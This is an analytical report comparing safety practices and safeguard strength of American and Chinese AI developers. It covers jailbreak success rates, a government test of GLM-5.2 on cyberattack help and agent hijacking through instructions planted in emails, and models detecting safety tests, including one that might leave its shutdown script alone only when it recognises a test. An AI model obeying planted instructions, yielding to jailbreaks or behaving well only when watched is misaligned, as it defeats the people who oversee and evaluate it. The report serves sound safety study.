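Even the best of these rates is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried fifty times would get through at least once with a probability of

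1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51

At 5.7 percent the probability would be about 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and a developer can ban the account. A single success also isn't enough to make a weapon. But an attacker can choose the weakest model available, so FAR.AI gives more weight to the worst safeguards than to the average.

### An American government test of a Chinese model

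CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after Zhipu released the model. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. GLM-5.2 was about level with the six-month-older GPT-5.2 in general ability, and about level with the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that CAISI then set, which involved turning real software flaws into working attacks but didn't mention a criminal purpose. Zhipu's training seems to have taught the model to react more to an openly bad motive than to what its help would make possible.

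Refusing such tasks would also hinder security teams. GLM-5.2 is less dangerous in this respect than the best American models would be without their safeguards. On the full set of 41 software flaws, it achieved 21.4 percent of the possible steps towards a complete attack, compared with 38.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. For that comparison, CAISI had turned off the American companies' outer safeguards, which are on when an ordinary customer uses GPT-5.5. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 without any safeguards.

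GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were. It didn't grade accuracy, so a detailed answer that would fail in a laboratory counts as much against the model as a correct one.

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI used a program to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

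CAISI tested the two countries' models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it reached the American models through commercial services, with whatever filters the developers had added for the public. The safeguard tests therefore compare a Chinese model alone with American models plus their filters. The results fairly represent the safeguards that an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 would face. Zhipu's own chatbot might be better protected, because Chinese companies put much of their effort into the service around the model, which is also what Chinese rules cover.

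Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that the difference can be large. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Comparing services would probably narrow the gap between the countries, and comparing downloaded models with their refusals removed would widen it. CAISI didn't test models altered this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2.

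### How far to trust the evaluators

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the American government has an interest in persuading buyers that Chinese models are unsafe. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and sits on a Chinese standards group, and DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro. Yet both published results that go against those interests. CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and Concordia AI's monitor ranks American models above Chinese ones. Because the two have opposite reasons to bias their results, their agreement that the best American safeguards are stronger is better evidence than either evaluation alone.

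F5 Labs describes GLM-5.2 as a highly capable model with weak security, while CAISI found it moderately robust to public jailbreaks. CAISI was partly comparing it with other Chinese open-weight models, which did worse, while F5 Labs was comparing it with the whole field. The two also used different attacks. A single security score would not show that GLM-5.2 resists some attacks well but cooperates with some dangerous tasks without any attack.

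All of these tests may overstate how safe models are, because many models can recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. Concordia AI also saw this with V4 Pro. The problem is more serious for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of jailbreaks. A model may leave its shutdown script alone only because it has recognised the test, whereas a jailbreak that produces usable instructions shows that the safeguard failed, whether or not the model recognised the test.

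### Do two companies account for the American lead?

The host of The Cognitive Revolution argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves, and that much of the reported gap with China would disappear without them. The argument is favorable to Anthropic, which sponsors the podcast, so it is worth checking against the grades.

The table below uses the institute's figures. The top row shows the exact overall scores, and the other rows show letter grades converted to points, with an F as zero. The American group includes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

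| Measure | All five American companies | Without Anthropic and OpenAI | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

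Leaving out the two companies cuts the American lead in the institute's overall score from 1.04 points to 0.59, or by 44 percent. If Google DeepMind is left out too, the remaining American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese companies, so most of the American lead comes from three companies.

The calculation is also a little unfair to the United States, because removing the two best performers from any group lowers its average. If we also leave out the two best Chinese companies, only DeepSeek remains, with 0.47, and the American lead is 0.86. With so few companies, the result depends nearly as much on which ones we drop as on which country they come from.

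The claim holds up best for current harms, where the Chinese companies score higher than the remaining American companies. The institute appears to round scores down to a letter grade, but rounding can't explain the gap, because even if Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each just missed the next grade, their average would be below 1.34. The current harms category includes standard safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use. It is closer to content safety than to frontier safety, and the military indicator may have lowered some American companies' scores, so the results don't show that Chinese models are harder to misuse.

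As of June 2026, the American lead in testing for severe risks and publishing the results extended beyond the two best-known companies. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, while even xAI got a D-. An F can stand for any score up to about 0.7, so the true Chinese average is probably above zero, but the American companies besides those two would still be well ahead.

The host was talking mainly about safeguards, where the evidence supports him better. FAR.AI found a more than hundredfold gap between the two leaders and xAI, and F5 Labs put Grok well below GLM-5.2. Concordia AI's safety scores for 47 models would allow a more direct calculation than the institute's grades, which depend heavily on documents.

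Google's risk assessment grade and its jailbreak results measure different things. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet attacks costing less than $300 got past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards. The grade reflects which dangers the company tests for and whether it lets outsiders check, not how well a particular model's safeguards work. The jailbreak tests do measure that, but they don't show whether the company would delay a model that failed them.

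## Does the division of research explain the difference?

The division of research explains part of the difference. A company can use its own research more easily than anyone else's, particularly when the work depends on an unreleased model. But xAI and Google had models, researchers and computing power, and still left known weaknesses unfixed. In China, university and state research has had a clear route into products mainly where regulators enforced its use, and that enforcement has mostly concerned content. Several other causes, such as chip shortages and founders' beliefs, could explain much of the same evidence.

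### The case for in-house research

The argument goes like this:

1. To turn a finding into practice, someone needs access to the model, enough computing power, and authority over training and release.
2. A developer's own researchers are closer to all three than outsiders are.
3. The leading Western developers do more in-house safety research than Chinese developers and have more computing power.
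4. So more findings become practice in the West.

In his contribution to the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society makes a strong case that testers need access to saved copies of a model from different stages of training and to records of its internal activity. He says they also need to understand how safety training affects the model's other abilities. Organisations that build frontier models acquire this expertise, and outsiders can't easily get it by sending prompts to a finished product. But Triolo's example is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory that trains its own models. His argument therefore implies that researchers who build models have the advantage, whether or not they work for a company.

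Authority is the weakest part of the argument, because executives hold it rather than safety researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked inside the company and still struggled to get the chips it had been promised. Executives do sometimes put safety first. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to give itself more time to improve safeguards, according to 刘, a reporter at the business news outlet Yicai. Only Anthropic's leaders could order that delay, although an outside researcher could have recommended it.

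Clement Neo, co-founder of the Singapore testing firm Neo Research, also thinks in-house research matters. He told the South China Morning Post that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research on models that recognise safety tests, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability. But Anthropic, the company with the most research on the problem, also had the model with the highest score on his firm's measure of test recognition. Constantin reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. More capable models tend to recognise tests more often, so Anthropic's research may have helped, but not enough to offset its models' growing capability.

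### xAI, Meta and Google

Models, chips and authority are not enough to make a company strong on safety, because xAI has all three and still falls well short of Anthropic. Grok was far easier to jailbreak, even though other developers already used defences that would have helped. On the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

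Meta is a milder case. It has a safety policy and tests its models, and it showed with DPO that it could use a university's method in a very large training run. It still got only a D+ on the index.

A defender of in-house research could reply that we should expect xAI and Meta to do worse because they do less safety research than Anthropic. That is reasonable, but it leaves open why Anthropic chose to do so much research and xAI didn't. Leaders who worry about severe risks will probably hire more safety researchers and also spend more on safeguards. Comparing companies would then make the research look more effective than it is, because the leaders' concern would be causing both the research and the safeguards.

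Google's result is harder to explain. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research and doesn't lack computing power, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also cheap to jailbreak.

The Chinese changes of autumn 2026 raise a similar problem. Several companies tightened their practices within about two months, but nobody has reported a matching shift of research from universities into companies. The companies disclose so little that they may have been building up safety teams unnoticed. Still, DeepSeek took its red-line categories from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so at least one company could use outside research once it wanted to.

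The in-house argument is strongest for safeguards that depend on a company's private systems, such as Anthropic's probe and OpenAI's monitoring of unreleased models. An outsider could invent the general method behind either, but would need the company's help to make it work. In-house research probably explains why the best American safeguards are so good, but it doesn't explain why other American companies failed to copy the easier parts.

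### The case for universities and the state

Every developer can read published university research, which is often not true of company research. Suppose a company keeps its own team's findings private and adopts half of them, so that each finding leads to 0.5 adoptions on average. A published finding that any of nine Chinese developers could use would match that average if each developer had only about a 6 percent chance of adopting it (9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.5). Developers adopted Stanford's DPO much more often than that. Open weights also help. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek defends them partly by arguing that they speed up academic research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

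Professors' jobs also don't depend on a product launching on time. Gyges's criticism of METR, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, applies less to a university group testing downloaded weights.

The strongest argument for the Chinese arrangement is that the state can make every company act at once. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, visited China for two weeks in July 2026 and described the trip in an episode that Anthropic sponsored. He points out that the government kept companies from launching their chatbots for roughly six months in 2023 while it wrote standards. Companies now talk to the Cyberspace Administration weekly, and sometimes daily. He found that they generally accept its authority, though he doubts they would have told him if they didn't.

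The response to the OpenClaw agent in early 2026 shows that the state can spread security advice to far more people than a university paper on the same flaws would have reached. The national cyber emergency team wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide that covered everything from installing the agent to removing it, and the AI Industry Alliance began testing cloud providers, according to Concordia AI.

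### Where that case runs into trouble

Chinese researchers can download finished models, but they usually can't get the internal records and copies saved during training that Triolo describes. Shanghai AI Laboratory has these only for its own models. Triolo finds little public evidence that the lab has legal power to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its test results automatically affect regulatory approval. Those companies also have a reason to refuse the lab access, because it develops models and has commercial operations of its own.

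Academic incentives may also make adoption less likely. Labenz describes the Chinese safety researchers he met as fairly conventional academics who had moved up step by step from doctorate to professorship. Papers help academics advance, and six months spent fitting a safety filter into Alibaba's products might produce none. This could help explain why Peking University's Safe RLHF and Shanghai's AgentDoG have so little visible use in frontier models. But Stanford academics face similar incentives, and companies adopted Stanford's DPO within months, probably because it saved them money.

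Researchers with no product to sell may still depend on the state. A professor who had published widely on AI safety told Labenz that his colleagues don't really read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, because it is too political. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority has more influence on the official agenda than a professor who disagrees with it.

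The state's priorities can also displace those of researchers. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a report by two research groups, which found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly included political requirements. TC260 could use those standards to make every developer test for deception, but its content standard does not cover deception.

Companies can also weaken a state requirement before it takes effect. Labenz says an early draft of China's AI rules required accurate outputs, and the government softened it after companies explained that they couldn't guarantee accuracy. That was probably sensible. A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 would require AI companies to monitor for the mass production of malicious code and report it. This is a better test of companies' influence because they could comply, at some cost. If the requirement survives, the state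 will have imposed a safeguard on the whole industry that is much closer to frontier safety than its content rules are.

So far, the state's power explains why Chinese developers have put so much work into content safety, but it doesn't explain much about frontier safety, because the government has rarely used its power in that area.

### Distance from the frontier, chips and open weights

Developers that are behind may see less need for safeguards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that while China's general-purpose models lagged, Chinese decision makers treated the safety of such models as a distant, low-priority concern. The decision makers' language has changed as Chinese models approach the frontier, but she isn't sure they will act.

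Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups with Meta when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta could reason that OpenAI had already sold equally capable models for a year, that people had jailbroken them, and that nothing terrible had happened. Labenz thinks Meta has been right so far, and that some Chinese start-ups reason the same way. He estimates that their models are about nine months behind the American ones.

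The weak point in this reasoning is that the earlier models ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor users and ban accounts. A year without a disaster under those conditions is weaker evidence of what will happen when anyone can run a similar model without those controls.

Distance from the frontier explains the timing of the autumn changes fairly well. It also fits DeepSeek's policy of applying less scrutiny when someone else has already released a stronger open-weight model. But it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic put its weapons filters on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so a nine-month lag would predict similar safeguards at DeepSeek by February 2026, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was still weak against jailbreaks in August 2026. Google also had weak safeguards, even though it was close to the frontier.

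The chip shortage that Chinese developers complained about to Graylin is real. Practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through partners abroad, and their engineers spend extra time adapting models to domestic hardware. The shortage therefore reduces both the chips and the staff time available for safety work.

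This explains well why there is nothing like OpenAI's monitoring, but it doesn't explain the missing disclosures well, because publishing a test a company has already run takes almost no computing power.

Releasing weights openly creates a different problem, because a company's filters don't come with the download. Chinese rules mostly cover services, and several people told Labenz that this makes sense for models with trillions of parameters. They argued that nobody can run such a model on a laptop, so most people will use it through a business with its own safeguards. Labenz thinks Chinese officials are confident that they could make a dangerous model disappear within China by pressuring cloud companies. He points out that other governments couldn't do the same.

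Labenz reports that on Concordia AI's charts, closed models are mostly at or above the line where safety keeps up with ability, while open-weight models tend to be below it. Most of the closed models are American and most of the open ones are Chinese, so the charts can't separate the effect of openness from that of country. Grok's owner keeps its leading model closed, but that hasn't made it hard to jailbreak.

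### Beliefs, customers and the government's role

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a speaker named Schneider attributes the difference to the companies' founders. He argues that anyone in the West who wanted to build AI in the 2010s had to believe it would change society in strange and uncomfortable ways, and he mentions Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reading science fiction. He thinks the Chinese still mostly see AI as a normal technology with a lot of room for growth.

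This would explain why OpenAI and Anthropic started safety research before customers asked for it. Elon Musk is a counterexample, because he has warned about AI for more than a decade and owns the American company with some of the weakest safeguards. Schneider's description of China may also be too broad. Senior leaders at one large Chinese technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones. They said an AI agent sends them a daily report on the American safety debate. Such claims are easy to make to a visitor, so the company's spending on safety would be better evidence.

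Customers and courts give companies reasons to act on safety whatever their founders believe. Labenz got the impression that large, established Chinese companies take safety more seriously than start-ups do, perhaps because they have more to lose. The pattern isn't reliable, though. Zhipu, a start-up, has almost the same score on the index as Alibaba, and DeepSeek, another start-up, wrote the most detailed release policy of any Chinese developer.

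Legal pressure is growing too. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court on harm caused by AI. A provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers have a greater duty of care when a system is more autonomous. A company that sells agents therefore has a good reason to keep records of its safety tests, which could help it show that it was careful. Her review covers the weeks just before the autumn releases, but Framework 3.0 appeared in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing whether the opinion or the framework mattered more.

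Labenz guesses that Chinese companies think setting standards is the government's job, and that this is why those that signed the Seoul commitments hadn't published the frameworks they promised. The companies talk to regulators constantly, and the government already has a framework, so publishing their own might look like overstepping. He doesn't excuse the broken promises, and he expects the companies to meet tougher standards as the government introduces them.

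The way China produced its domestic commitments supports him. Wang (2025) reports that CAICT led the launch of the July 2025 version with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. CAICT also said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Research bodies and the state thus led the work on a document about what companies should do.

However, the companies that signed at Seoul must have thought at the time that writing a framework was acceptable. DeepSeek published its own policy in December 2026, apparently without trouble from the government. Labenz may have noticed a convenient habit, since waiting for the government also saves companies work.

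### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These causes can operate together, and most of the available evidence fits more than one. For each cause, the table lists a result that would favour it over the others.

| Possible main cause | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| In-house research | A company's safeguards improve after it builds a research team, without a new rule, an incident or a jump in its models' abilities |
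| Distance from the frontier | Chinese and Western developers add the same safeguard at the same level of ability, even if they do so months apart |
| Shortage of computing power | A company that gets more chips expands its expensive tests and monitoring, while its cheap measures stay the same |
| Open weights | The same company protects its closed models much better than its open ones, even when both are equally capable |
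| Founders' beliefs | A company keeps costly safeguards that no law or customer requires, then weakens them after its leaders change |
| Customers and courts | Changes follow rulings and large contracts, and start with the most exposed companies |
| Leaving standards to the government | Companies do well on whatever regulators test and neglect the rest, whatever their size or abilities |

Some of these tests may soon be possible. Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more domestic chips by the end of 2026, and better access to Nvidia hardware abroad. If that happens and they still do little safety testing that needs a lot of computing power a year later, the chip shortage was probably not the main reason. Alibaba now keeps a more powerful version of its flagship private, so a tester could compare its safeguards with those of the open version. Lab leaders told Graylin that Alibaba had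 closed some models for business reasons. This makes the comparison more useful, since danger wasn't the only reason for closing them.

For now, distance from the frontier and pressure from regulators look like the best explanations for the timing of the Chinese changes. Leaders' priorities probably explain more of the difference between Anthropic and xAI, which operate in the same country under similar laws. In-house research matters most once a company has decided to act, because it affects how good its safeguards are and how much they cost.

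### Combining the two arrangements

Some universities and companies already have close ties. The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes Tsinghua as the institution behind Zhipu and many other start-ups. That should make it easier for a Tsinghua researcher to find someone at Zhipu who will listen, but Zhipu still hasn't published a safety framework.

Access programmes let outsiders work with models they couldn't otherwise use. METR's staff at Anthropic have the deepest access of this kind. MiniMax plans to offer the restricted abilities of its M4 model to approved Chinese research institutions. This could help researchers study dangerous abilities before everyone has them. But Ma's report doesn't mention access to training records or any role in release decisions, and researchers would need at least one of these to do much of what an in-house team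 does.

Public money can pay for chips without making researchers depend on a developer. For example, the UK institute's Alignment Project helps a university turn a finding into a working method, but a developer still has to assign engineers to adopt the result. A grant that also paid for a researcher to spend six months inside a company would help with adoption.

Joint laboratories help with adoption only if a developer joins them. According to Beijing Normal University's announcement, *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment brings together the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Beijing Normal University. The announcement names no AI company among the institutions that run it. Anthropic staff did work with AE Studio on removable knowledge and helped write the paper, but even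 they have not put the method into Claude.

A Chinese group seems to be working on a similar idea. At an event around the Shanghai conference, Labenz saw a presentation on confining hazardous abilities to particular "experts", the specialised parts of some large models, so that a developer could switch off or remove those experts. He couldn't find a published paper on the method. It could suit Chinese companies that release open weights. But if developers have to use it from early in training, as they do with AE Studio's method, the researchers will need a developer willing to risk a large training run on it.

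Tsinghua's new hub is one Chinese attempt to build something between a university and a nonprofit. It is called 清智人工智能安全枢纽, roughly the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub, and it opened with an international research meeting, according to a notice dated 21 July (Tsinghua University, 2026). Labenz, who attended the launch, says the hub has five founding board members, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. It will host visiting researchers from abroad and pay for its own students to work at similar hubs in other countries.

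The organisers told the audience that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and Labenz assumed it was philanthropic. Private money could give researchers more freedom to work on problems that the state considers unlikely or far off. But the hub is part of Tsinghua's College of AI, so it won't have the independence of an American nonprofit.

Labenz doesn't mention a developer among the hub's partners, or any arrangement for testing unreleased models. The hub would therefore most likely influence companies through the people it trains. A student could spend a year there, work with METR or Apollo Research abroad, and then take a job at Zhipu. They would know how to test models for deception, but would still need chips and a manager willing to delay a launch.
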